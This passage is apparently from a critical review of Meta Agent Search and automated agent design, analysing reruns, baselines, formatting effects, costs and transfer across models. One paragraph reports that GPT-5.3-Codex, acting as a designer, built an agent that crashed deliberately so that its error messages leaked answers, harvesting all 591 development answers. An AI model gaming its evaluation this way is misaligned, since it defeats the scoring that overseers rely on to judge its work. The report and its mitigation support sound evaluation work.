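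GPT-4o's copying from the archive suggests another explanation. The seeds scored between 23.8% and 39.0% on MGSM. If they share some weakness in their prompts or structure, a meta agent that starts by reading seven of them is likely to pass it on, and one that starts from nothing might avoid it. (On DROP the seeds were much nearer the eventual winner, so copying them would have done less harm.)

The 14.1-point difference between the two MGSM runs could also have been chance. It is nearly the same amount as the seeded search gained over the best baseline. With one run of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of the seeds from ordinary variation between runs. Early designs influence later ones, so one good idea in the third iteration could plausibly shift everything after it. If the variation between runs is close to this large, 53.4 is a poor guide to what the method typically achieves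 on mathematics, and could as easily be too low as too high. Three or four repeats of each condition, at about $300 a run, would settle whether the seeds made the difference. Later reruns by other researchers give some idea of the variation.

### How strong the baselines were

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline, and the mathematics baselines are surprisingly weak. Chain-of-Thought with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 scored 28.0% on MGSM. Hu and colleagues measured 34.9% for the same agent on GSM8K, which has similar grade-school questions in English only.

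Other researchers got much higher scores from this model. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with different reply formats. Averaged over several wordings of the prompt, it scored 76.0% in plain text and 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, a data format that puts text in labelled fields, without specifying the fields. When the prompt also specified one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, the average fell to 49.3%, with a standard deviation of 12 points across wordings.

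Hu and colleagues' agent framework uses the last of these arrangements. Every call to GPT-3.5 includes an instruction to reply in an exact JSON format with no fields missing, typically one called "thinking" and another called "answer". So there is a decent chance that the reply format lowered the baseline scores. The two studies used different samples of questions, and Tam and colleagues had another language model extract the final answer from each reply, so untidy formatting mattered less. Still, the 41-point gap between 34.9% and 76.0% is too large for these differences alone to explain. The best agent from the MGSM search later reached 69.5% on GSM8K, which is less than GPT-3.5 scored in the plain-text condition with a single call per question.

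There is no equally direct comparison for MGSM, because the results table in simple-evals has no row for GPT-3.5. The table does list 87.0% for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with simple plain-text instructions. OpenAI's announcement of that model gives 75.5% for Google's Gemini Flash and 71.7% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. These are different and mostly newer models, so their scores can't establish what GPT-3.5 should have scored, but they make 53.4% look less impressive for school mathematics in mid-2024.

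A required format can hurt reasoning by making a model answer before it reasons. Tam and colleagues found that on a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode, a setting that forces valid JSON, put the answer before the reasoning in every reply. A model that writes its answer first gets no benefit from reasoning it writes afterwards. Hu and colleagues' framework lists "thinking" first, which may prevent this, but they don't report how often the replies kept to that order.

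The other way is that formatting takes up some of the model's limited ability. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this on newer models with hard competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whether or not it had to use JSON, while GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Equally detailed instructions without the JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's score much less, so prompt length explains only part of the loss. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four of Fan's models, JSON made no significant difference. When GPT-4o mini reasoned freely first and converted its solution to JSON afterwards, it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

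This evidence applies only imperfectly to Meta Agent Search. Fan used a long specification with many fields, while the framework usually requires two. Studies also disagree about how general the effect is. Fan cites a 2026 causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But Fan's account predicts a loss when a model is working near its limit, and GPT-3.5 on multilingual word problems is that kind of case.

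Hu and colleagues applied the same format to every agent, so the comparison between discovered and hand-designed agents is fair within the framework. But some of the 14.4-point gain on MGSM may come from agents that are good at working around the handicap of that format, and a user who let GPT-3.5 reply in plain text wouldn't benefit from that skill. This would also explain why the gains varied across benchmarks. Tam and colleagues found that strict formats hurt performance on reasoning tasks but did little harm, and sometimes helped, on tasks where the model picks from a fixed list. The search likewise gained most where the model had to work out an answer and least on the multiple-choice exams. Gains would also be smallest on those exams if the model lacked the knowledge to answer them, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

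Some evidence suggests that the format doesn't explain the whole gain. Self-Refine and Self-Consistency also made several calls and so had chances to recover from a bad first reply, but they scored 27.5% and 28.2% on MGSM, no better than a single chain of thought. If the discovered agents were overcoming the format's handicap, they must have done so through something more specific than repetition. Rerunning Chain-of-Thought on the same 800 questions, with free reasoning and a second call that only extracts the answer, would test how much the format matters.

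### Unequal numbers of calls

Hu and colleagues didn't hold computation equal either. Role Assignment calls the model twice per question and Self-Consistency five or six times, depending on how it combines its answers, while the winning ARC agent can make up to 41 calls. Because the score ignored computation, nothing limited how many calls a discovered agent could make, while the baselines kept the limits the researchers had set.

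How much this matters depends on whether the agent can tell a good answer from a bad one. On MGSM and DROP it has no way to check its answers, and extra calls didn't reliably help the baselines. Self-Consistency beat Chain-of-Thought by only 0.2 points on each, and Self-Refine did five points worse than Chain-of-Thought on DROP. LLM Debate did gain 11 points on MGSM, which suggests that how an agent uses its calls matters more there than how many it makes. The discovered agents don't always need many calls, either. The Verified Multimodal Agent, which Hu and colleagues print from the MGSM search, makes three. The first asks GPT-3.5 for a visual representation of the problem (in text, since the model can produce nothing else), the second checks that representation, and the third uses it to solve the problem. The paper gives no separate score for this agent and doesn't print the code of the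 one that scored 53.4%, so the number of calls behind the main MGSM result is unknown.

ARC is different because agents can test their programs on the puzzle's examples, so an agent with a large budget should beat one with a small budget even if its design is otherwise poor. Hu and colleagues didn't include the natural control, an agent that has GPT-3.5 write 41 programs independently, runs them all on the examples and submits the one that gets the most right. If that agent scored about 13.7%, the main finding of the ARC search would be that more attempts help.

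## Independent reruns, learning from the archive, and cost

Hu and colleagues ran the standard search once per benchmark, so their results can't show what a typical run achieves. Batu El, Mert Yuksekgonul and James Zou of Stanford University repeated it in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. As in the original, GPT-4o was the meta agent and GPT-3.5 ran inside the agents. They tested on MGSM, DROP, MMLU and GPQA, with three runs of each kind. Every run started from seven hand-designed agents and lasted 30 iterations.

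To choose a winner, they scored every agent on training questions, using as many as the original validation sets contained, and picked the highest scorer. They then ran it on separate test questions, 200 for most benchmarks and 160 for GPQA.

### What the meta agent should read

El and colleagues compared three rules for what goes into GPT-4o's prompt before it writes the next agent:

- Cumulative: all earlier agents with their scores, as in the original algorithm.
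- Parallel: only the seven starting agents. No new design can influence a later one, so a run amounts to 30 separate attempts.
- Evolutionary: the seven agents with the highest training scores so far.

The table gives test scores for the agent that did best in training. The figures in brackets appear to be standard deviations over the three runs.

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative (original) | Parallel | Evolutionary |
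|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 64.8 (1.3) | 71.9 (3.2) | 72.6 (7.8) | 73.2 (5.1) |
| MGSM | 38.4 (2.8) | 41.2 (4.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 53.5 (2.0) |
| MMLU | 62.8 (2.3) | 66.2 (4.2) | 67.8 (0.8) | 65.8 (3.3) |
| GPQA | 30.0 (2.4) | 29.7 (2.7) | 31.3 (0.0) | 28.5 (3.1) |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The original method gained 3.2 points on average, less than half of what GPT-4o gained without using its own earlier designs. On MGSM it gained 2.8 points, compared with the 14.4 that Hu and colleagues reported. The MMLU gain came closest to the original result, at 3.4 points compared with 3.7, while the DROP gain fell by about half, from 13.6 points to 7.1.

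The gains are probably smaller in part because of how the original study picked its winners. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says Hu and colleagues confirmed that they ran all the candidate agents on the test set and reported the best. As calculated earlier, this would add three to four points on MGSM even if all the designs were equally good, which leaves most of the discrepancy unexplained. The original run may also have been lucky, since its score of 53.4 is about two and a half standard deviations above the average of the three cumulative reruns.

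A more surprising result from El and colleagues is that the parallel search had the best test average, even though its meta agent never sees earlier discoveries. If the meta agent learned from its discoveries, the parallel search should have done worst. The evolutionary search led on the training questions, where its best agents averaged 60.3, against 60.0 for parallel and 55.0 for cumulative. Its lead over parallel was wider in the average of the top 15 agents, 53.1 to 51.2. This advantage disappeared on new questions. Some loss is to be expected, because a search that keeps choosing parents by their scores on the same training questions will favour agents that were lucky on those questions. The 0.7-point gap between parallel and evolutionary on the test is too small to rank them.

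It is less clear why the full archive did worse. By the last iteration, the cumulative search shows GPT-4o 36 programs, while the other two always show it seven. The parallel and evolutionary searches show it programs of quite different quality but did about equally well, which suggests that the number of programs matters more than which ones they are. Another possibility is that seeing broken agents leads GPT-4o to write worse ones. In the cumulative runs on GPQA, even the 15 best agents averaged only 20.7% in training, when guessing would score about 25%, so some of them must have failed almost completely. The cumulative search keeps showing such agents to GPT-4o. Testing a search that shows it seven agents drawn at random from the archive would help separate these explanations.

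Three runs are also few. With three runs on each side, a difference has to be roughly three times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On MGSM, the evolutionary search led the cumulative one by 12.3 points with a standard error of about 3.0, which passes. The parallel search led by 10.6 points with a standard error of

√(4.8²/3 + 7.6²/3) ≈ 5.2,

which doesn't. The overall result also depends heavily on this one benchmark. Without MGSM, the averages are 55.9 for cumulative, 57.2 for parallel and 55.8 for evolutionary. So the evidence that reading everything does harm comes mainly from school mathematics. The evidence that it does any good is missing on all four benchmarks. El and colleagues didn't test ARC, where Hu and colleagues described their stepping stones.

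Two other reruns also suggest that the meta agent learns little about design from its archive. If it were learning, its best agents should appear late in the run. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta Agent Search reached its best design around iteration 3 of 30 on average. Jwalapuram and colleagues, using GPT-5 on GPQA, saw validation scores peak early and then fall or level off.

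### Thirty designs, similar mistakes

A search produces 30 agents, and its user normally keeps one. If the agents were good at different questions, a user could get more from them by sending each question to the agent most likely to solve it. To find out, El and colleagues represented each agent as a list of its scores on the training questions and measured the cosine similarity between lists. When every score is 0 or 1, this is

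(questions both agents solve) / √(questions the first solves × questions the second solves).

It equals 1 if two agents solve exactly the same questions and 0 if they have none in common.

El and colleagues concluded that the agents often behave alike, most of all under the evolutionary rule. The cumulative search had the lowest similarity overall, but partly because its agents scored low. If two agents' results are independent, their similarity will be about 0.7 when each solves 70% of the questions and about 0.3 when each solves 30%. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report similar trends with a measure that counts the questions on which two agents differ.

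They also counted how many questions at least one agent solved, pooling the 90 agents from the three runs of each kind. Parallel covered 95.9%, evolutionary 94.4% and cumulative 94.2%. These figures mean little on multiple-choice tests, because at least one of 90 agents guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right option for every question. They therefore don't show that a good method of choosing between agents could almost double the score. On GPQA, the cumulative and evolutionary searches each covered only 91.9%, so all 90 agents got the same questions wrong about 8% of the time, which random guessers wouldn't do.

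### When a search pays for itself

A run cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks, according to Hu and colleagues. Writing the agents can be a very small part of that cost. In the rerun by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a working design for 6 cents, and testing it cost $10.19. From their figures, 30 attempts cost about $245, including about $3 for writing. They also found that 23% of the designs crashed or scored zero. They count these as waste, but broken agents cost little to test and made up only about 3% of the total cost.

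El and colleagues found that the designed agents also cost more to run than the starting agents. Average cost per question was highest for agents from the cumulative search, followed by those from the evolutionary search and then the parallel search. Whether the higher accuracy is worth the extra cost depends on how many questions the agent will answer.

Let C0 be the cost of the search, a an agent's accuracy and c its cost per question, with b for the baseline and d for the designed agent. After n questions, the baseline has cost n·c_b and solved n·a_b, so each correct answer has cost c_b / a_b. For the designed agent, the cost per correct answer is

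(C0 + n·c_d) / (n·a_d).

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the break-even point:

n = C0·a_b / (a_d·c_b − a_b·c_d).

The bottom of this fraction is positive only if

a_d / a_b > c_d / c_b,

so the ratio of the accuracies has to exceed the ratio of the running costs. If it doesn't, the designed agent never catches up, however many questions it answers and however cheap the search was.

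Suppose a search costs $300. The baseline gets 60% right at $0.010 a question, and the designed agent gets 72% right at $0.011. Accuracy has gone up by a factor of 1.2 and cost by a factor of 1.1, so the agent will eventually pay off:

n = 300 × 0.60 / (0.72 × 0.010 − 0.60 × 0.011) = 180 / 0.0006 = 300,000.

The break-even point depends heavily on running cost. At $0.010 a question, the designed agent would break even after 150,000 questions, but at $0.012 it never would.

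In the experiments by El and colleagues, only the parallel search produced agents that broke even, after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. The original cumulative method never broke even on any benchmark, and no method did on MGSM or GPQA. On MGSM, the evolutionary search raised accuracy from 38.4 to 53.5, a factor of 1.39, but did not lower the cost per correct answer, so its agent must have cost at least 39% more per question than the baseline.

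Cost per correct answer is a sensible measure when someone can check the answers cheaply and try again after a failure, and El and colleagues say that their analysis suits such cases best. Many users can't do that. If a correct answer is worth v dollars and a wrong one nothing, the designed agent pays off after

n = C0 / (v·(a_d − a_b) − (c_d − c_b))

questions. With the numbers from the example and v = $0.10, that is about 27,000 questions instead of 300,000, and with v = $1 it is about 2,500. So "never" in the analysis by El and colleagues means that the baseline is the cheaper source of correct answers. A company that loses a dollar on every mistake might still be right to pay for the search.

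### Reruns by the builders of rival systems

Most other reruns come from researchers presenting a competing method. They had more reason to tune their own system than to tune Meta Agent Search, which they usually ran with default settings.

The best-known comparison is by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*. AFlow also searches over agents written in code, but it chooses a parent for each new design. With n candidates, candidate i has the probability

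0.2·(1/n) + 0.8·exp(0.4·(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4·(sⱼ − s_max))

of being chosen, where s is a candidate's score and the candidates are the top designs plus the blank starting template. The first term keeps every candidate in play and the second favours high scores. A language model then makes one change to the chosen parent, guided by a record of which earlier changes to that parent helped and by logs of its answers. Meta Agent Search has no such parent rule, and its meta agent sees no logs.

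Zhang and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search for 30 iterations and AFlow for 20, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer and GPT-4o mini inside the agents. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming, below AFlow (80.3), five-sample Self-Consistency (76.0) and a single direct call to the model (72.8). On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, Meta Agent Search scored 53.4, compared with 71.8 for the single call.

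A result that far below a single call is suspicious, because the standard archive starts with Chain-of-Thought and Self-Consistency, and the agent in it that scores best on validation questions should rarely be much worse than either. The setup may have been at fault. Users have to adapt Meta Agent Search to each new domain by hand, whereas AFlow came with ready-made components for writing and testing programs. AFlow's lead was largest in programming and on hard mathematics problems, where such components help most. Requiring replies in JSON may also have lowered the discovered agents' scores, if the baselines didn't have the same requirement.

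Singh and colleagues got the opposite ranking with the same model inside the agents. Over five tests of mathematics and general knowledge, Meta Agent Search averaged 54.2, AFlow 52.5, and debate, the best hand-designed agent, 53.6. They chose each winner on validation questions and tested it at least eight times, so this is the fairest rerun by a rival. At best, it shows a small but real advantage. Meta Agent Search beat debate by about one point on four of the tests and lost to it on the fifth.

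Singh and colleagues' own method, Grammar Search, averaged 55.0 without a language model as designer. They cut four well-known agents into components, such as "write five answers", "debate for two rounds" and "take a majority vote", and added one component of their own. A set of rules determines which components can follow each other, and the program draws valid chains largely at random. Meta Agent Search averaged 0.8 points less, even though its meta agent can read code, reason about it and invent new designs. On these tests, recombining parts that people had already written seems to have been enough to get most of what the search found.

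Some published comparisons don't rerun the search. For mathematics, *MetaAgent-X* (2026) uses an agent that Hu and colleagues had already found on MGSM, with its original roles and way of combining answers. A low score for "ADAS" in such a comparison is evidence of how one old agent performs in a new setting, but it is little evidence of what a new search would find.

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six automatic design systems, including two from their own group, which also mostly did badly. They ran Meta Agent Search with the same model as the designer and within the agents. The table gives their results for GPT-5, with the cost of searching included. HLE-Maths is a set of very hard mathematics questions, SWE-bench Lite tests fixing real software, BrowseComp-Plus tests research in a large document collection, and SMFR is a synthetic test about share trades that the team wrote.

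| Task | Self-Consistency | Cost | Meta Agent Search | Cost | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.4 | $46 | 85.2 | $832 | 30 |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9 | $116 | 34.6 | $847 | 15 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 57.1 | $286 | 27.2 | $125 | 5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9 | $67 | 67.6 | $650 | 10 |
| SMFR | 57.0 | $478 | 20.2 | $427 | 10 |

Parts of this comparison are unfair to the search. Jwalapuram and colleagues cut most of the GPT-5 runs short to save money, and they report Self-Consistency's best score across several sets of runs, which favors the baseline. They also spread the cost of the search over only a few hundred test questions, so the cost per question looks much higher than it would in long use. These choices would not easily explain gaps of 16 to 37 points on the last three tasks.

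SMFR is the most instructive case because Jwalapuram and colleagues also built an agent for it by hand. One model call works out what the question asks, others look up prices and do the calculations for each investor, and ordinary Python code compares the results. With GPT-5, this agent scored 96.5%. Meta Agent Search could in principle have written an equivalent agent, since this one is a Python program that calls a language model, but the agent it found scored 20.2%. However, the human designers knew exactly how the questions were made, while the search had ten iterations and 16 validation questions.

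### Stronger designers

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o as their designer in 2024, and a better designer might make better use of its attempts. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It replaced the fixed loop of Meta Agent Search with an open-ended task, in which the designer has 12 or 24 hours to produce the best agent it can. The designer gets a sandboxed computer, a set of development problems and a service that scores its agent on them. It decides when to test, what to keep and when to stop. Lu and colleagues then run the finished agent on hidden test problems.

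The challenge covers five domains. The agents call Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). They call Claude Haiku 4.5 for repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) and working in a command line (Terminal-Bench). Each designer had three tries per domain.

| Domain | Baseline | Best designer | Its average score |
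|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 73.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 |

Only 5 of the 39 combinations of designer and domain beat the baseline on average. All three tries beat all three baseline runs in only two of them, Sonnet 4.6 on AIME and Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench. Lu and colleagues describe this as a failure to match human engineering, which is accurate for the last two domains, where the baseline is an established agent called Terminus-2. In the first three, the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with a standard prompt, so most designers worked for up to 12 hours and produced agents that did worse than an obvious starting point.

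The results improve quickly with better models. Opus 4.6 averaged 44.3% on SWE-bench and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench, and its successor, Opus 4.7, reached 60.9% and 39.3%. Both models are from the first half of 2026, so these scores are already a poor guide to what the newest designers can do.

The same designer could also produce very different agents from one try to the next. Kimi K2.5's three AIME agents scored 31.7%, 70.0% and 3.3%. Sonnet 4.6 produced two science agents that scored above 56% and one that scored zero. Several agents scored zero because they didn't save their answers as they worked, ran out of time and lost them all. Other designers settled on a simple agent early and stopped exploring, or spent their time fixing small bugs in an approach that was never going to work well. Designers that worked longer and left more time between tests tended to do better, while the number of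 tests hardly mattered. This is only a correlation, but it fits El and colleagues' finding that reading all the past results didn't help GPT-4o design better agents.

The best agents were simple. For the reasoning tasks, they sampled several answers in parallel, varied the prompts, ran code where it helped and took a majority vote. None used the elaborate tree searches or teams of planners and workers common in the research literature. Jwalapuram and colleagues likewise found that the best designs in their GPQA searches were those with some form of Self-Consistency. If good question-answering agents mostly sample and vote, there may be little for a long search to find on those tasks. On the software and command-line tasks, the best agents were short loops in which the model uses a few tools and checks its work before finishing.

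Stronger designers also found ways to cheat. While Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote an agent that crashed on purpose and put the contents of a question, including the correct answer, into its error message. The scoring service returned the message, and the designer repeated the trick until it had the answers to all 591 development questions in science. The answers didn't help on the hidden test. Meta Agent Search also sends error messages back to its meta agent, so anyone who runs it with a stronger model should keep the answers out of the data that agents receive.

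## Moving discovered agents to other language models

A search costs a few hundred dollars, and AI companies replace their models within months, so the cost is easier to justify if the discovered agent still works with the next model. Hu and colleagues report that it does. They ran the three ARC agents that scored highest with GPT-3.5, unchanged, on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They write that the discovered agents "consistently outperform the hand-designed agents, with a substantial gap".

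### The ARC results

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
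| Average gain of the three | 5.2 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 2.9 |

The best hand-designed agent is Self-Consistency on GPT-3.5 and Self-Refine on the other three models, where it ties with Quality-Diversity on GPT-4o.

On GPT-4o, all three discovered agents beat Self-Refine, by 7 to 14 points. On the two Claude models, most of them roughly tie with it, and the Structured Feedback agent, which won on GPT-3.5, scores slightly below it on both. The exception is the Dynamic Memory agent, which leads by 9.0 points on Sonnet, more than the 7.9-point margin of error. Its 3.4-point lead on Haiku is within the margin and amounts to ten extra successes in 300 attempts. As with the earlier ARC results, these margins are probably too narrow. So only one of the three agents beats Self-Refine "consistently", and the substantial gap appears mainly on one model.

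This comparison favors the hand-designed agents because it picks the best of the five separately for each model, after the scores are known. The search does much better if the best agent of each kind is chosen by its GPT-3.5 score and then moved to the other models. The discovered Structured Feedback agent then scores 5.0 against 5.3 for the hand-designed Self-Consistency agent on Haiku, but 30.0 against 19.7 on GPT-4o and 38.7 against 26.3 on Sonnet. However, someone with a new model can test five simple agents on it for very little money, and would find Self-Refine that way.

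The evidence also comes from one benchmark and one search. The three agents came from the same archive and probably share parts, so their results are weaker evidence than results from three independent agents would be. Hu and colleagues chose them by test score and apparently used the same 60 puzzles for every model. Any luck in GPT-3.5's replies would not carry over to a new model, but a design that happens to suit those 60 puzzles would keep that advantage with every model.

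Two features of the setup may have helped the agents on GPT-4o in particular. The same version of GPT-4o wrote and ran them, and a model may follow its own instructions unusually well. The Structured Feedback agent also makes more calls when the model is stronger, because each first draft that solves at least one example leads to seven more calls. Some of the advantage that carries over may therefore come from making more attempts.

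### Why the order changed

The Structured Feedback agent ranked first of the three on GPT-3.5 and last on every other model. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-3.5 needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models gain more from simple refinement.

The scores of the hand-designed agents give some support for this, since refinement seems to help more with better models. Self-Refine beat Chain-of-Thought by 0.7 points on GPT-3.5, 2.0 on Haiku, 5.3 on GPT-4o and 14.0 on Sonnet.

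There is much less evidence that weak models need elaborate feedback. On GPT-3.5 the three agents succeeded in 41, 40 and 38 attempts out of 300, so there was hardly any ranking for the other models to reverse. The Dynamic Memory agent's lead on those other models is the result that needs explaining. The Haiku results also count against the claim. Haiku scored lower than GPT-3.5 with all five hand-designed agents, so it was the weaker model on these puzzles, yet the agent with the elaborate feedback did worst on it.

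Another possible explanation is the bug that scrambles this agent's feedback, which hurts a model that could act on clear criticism more than one that would ignore it. This would explain the results on GPT-4o and Sonnet, but not on Haiku.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one agent's feedback (none, one plain critic, or three experts whose comments arrive intact) and its rounds of refinement (one, three or five). Extra first drafts would keep the number of model calls equal across versions, and every version would run on weak and strong models with new puzzles. If Hu and colleagues are right, the experts will help weak models more than strong ones, while extra rounds will help strong models more.

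More recent work suggests that a model's particular failures matter at least as much as its general strength. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) optimised agents separately for several small models on seven tasks, and 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model improved significantly. The more capable small models gained more. Ministral 3 8B had trouble editing files, so the search produced new tools to work around this. Such an agent may be of little help to a model that edits files well.

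### Memory designs moved from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini

Two of the original researchers later tested transfer on newer models. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) kept the agent fixed and searched only over its memory, the code that selects what to store from past attempts and what to show the model on a new task. GPT-5 wrote this code and GPT-5-nano ran the agent.

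The search differs from Meta Agent Search in what the meta agent receives. At each step, the meta agent gets up to five earlier designs and logs of their runs. The selection favors designs that succeeded often and that the meta agent has received less often. The search produced 43 designs in 11 steps.

The tasks were text games: household chores in ALFWorld, adventures in TextWorld, puzzles with changeable rules in Baba Is AI, and dungeons in MiniHack. For each game, Xiong and colleagues took the design with the highest success rate during the search and tested it on tasks that the search hadn't used. This avoided the ARC study's mistake of choosing agents by test score. They then replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and compared the learned designs with four hand-designed memories.

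| Memory | Average, GPT-5-nano | Average, GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld, mini | TextWorld, mini | Baba Is AI, mini | MiniHack, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.1 | 67.6 | 60.5 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| Best hand-designed | 8.6 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 68.8 | 38.0 | 16.7 |
| Learned | 12.3 | 53.9 | 87.1 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

The learned designs kept their lead on average and in three of the four games. In Baba Is AI they lost to Dynamic Cheatsheet, a hand-designed memory that keeps a running summary of lessons. Most of the individual differences are within the noise of three test runs, and only the ALFWorld lead is much larger than its standard error.

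The gain over no memory grew from 6.2 points with GPT-5-nano to 12.8 with the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that their designs give stronger support to more capable agents. In relative terms, however, the weaker model gained more. The learned memory doubled the success rate of GPT-5-nano, which failed at almost everything without it, and raised GPT-5-mini's by a little under a third.

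This is better evidence for transfer than the ARC table, but it is also an easier test. The two models belong to the same family. The memory code also calls a model itself, for instance to extract lessons from past attempts. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for all of those calls in the final tests, so only the model that reads the memories changed.

Xiong and colleagues also tried a greedy search on ALFWorld that always builds on the best design so far. With GPT-5-nano, the resulting design scored 11.9%, close to the 12.4% for the main search's design, and beat every hand-designed memory. With the stronger GPT-5-mini, it scored 77.1%, compared with 87.1% for the main search's design, and fell behind the best hand-designed memory.

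The three ARC agents also had almost equal scores on GPT-3.5, but their scores on Sonnet spanned nearly ten points. Searching with a cheap model saves money, but scores near the bottom of the scale are a poor basis for choosing between the leading designs. Testing the best five or ten on the model they will eventually run on would cost little more.

### Coding agents and current models

Most of the recent studies of transfer look at agents that repair software or work in a command line. These agents usually run on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such models already do some of what Chain-of-Thought and Self-Refine add from outside the model, so an agent has to help in other ways.

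*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to evolve a coding agent that rewrites its own code, then ran the agent with two other models on 200 SWE-bench tasks. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched with GPT-5.3-Codex and moved the result to six models on Terminal-Bench. *Harness^2* (2026) took an agent refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash and applied it to three other models on coding and office tasks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved its result from Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on GAIA2, a benchmark for assistant agents.

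| Study | Search model | New model | Gain over starting or default agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.5 |
| | | o3-mini | 10.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | 23.3 |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.1 |
| | | Qwen3.5-397B | 8.4 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 3.8 |
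| *Harness^2*, coding | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | 17.3 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.6 |
| | | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 |

Every gain is positive, but each is measured against a starting or default agent, which can be a weak baseline. With the starting agent in *Darwin Godel Machine*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks, fewer than o3-mini's 23.0%. With the evolved agent, Claude solved 59.5% and o3-mini solved 33.0%. The starting agent was evidently limiting Claude's performance, and much of the 40-point gain probably comes from removing that limitation. One of the changes was an editing tool that can replace a piece of text in a file, whereas the old tool had to rewrite the whole file.

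The test by Huang and colleagues had only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 points and the two smallest gains come to less than one task. Their agent also stores records of earlier runs and looks up similar cases before each new task. The six models therefore received records of GPT-5.3-Codex's runs on the benchmark along with the agent's code, and nobody has measured how much the records and the code each contributed to the gains.

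A model's general strength doesn't predict its gain well. In that study, GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50.0%, but GLM-5 gained six times as much as GPT-4.1. GLM-5 also gained the most on the coding tasks in *Harness^2*. It may have some basic difficulty with command-line work that both agents happen to fix.

Results can also differ for the same search method. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the designer and gave it access to the code, scores and logs of all earlier attempts. An agent it found for olympiad-level mathematics raised accuracy on 200 problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search hadn't used. But when *AutoSaddler* applied this method to GAIA2 and moved the resulting agent to Haiku 4.5, the agent scored 30.2%, against 30.0% for the default agent. Like most reruns of Meta Agent Search, this test was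 run by the builders of a rival system.

An average gain can also hide a loss. In *Elicitation or Expansion? (2026)*, optimising the agent raised Qwen3-8B's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, above that of the 32B model with the original agent, but it also made the agent less able to solve harder problems. The gains in the table would not show such a loss, because they are all overall scores.

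### Ten agents that mostly stopped helping

The broadest test found almost no transfer. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took ten agents that various search methods had developed with a small model and ran them unchanged on Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each agent attempted the full set of 108 software repairs from SWE-rebench, which the searches hadn't used, three times. They compared the agents with the blank agent from which every search had started.

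On DeepSeek, eight of the ten agents scored below the blank agent, and the other two scored less than a point above it. The ten agents averaged 1.6 points below the blank agent. On Qwen, most scored close to the blank agent's 13.9%, but one scored 21.0%. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ten agents developed for Terminal-Bench, and seven of them scored below the blank agent on Qwen.

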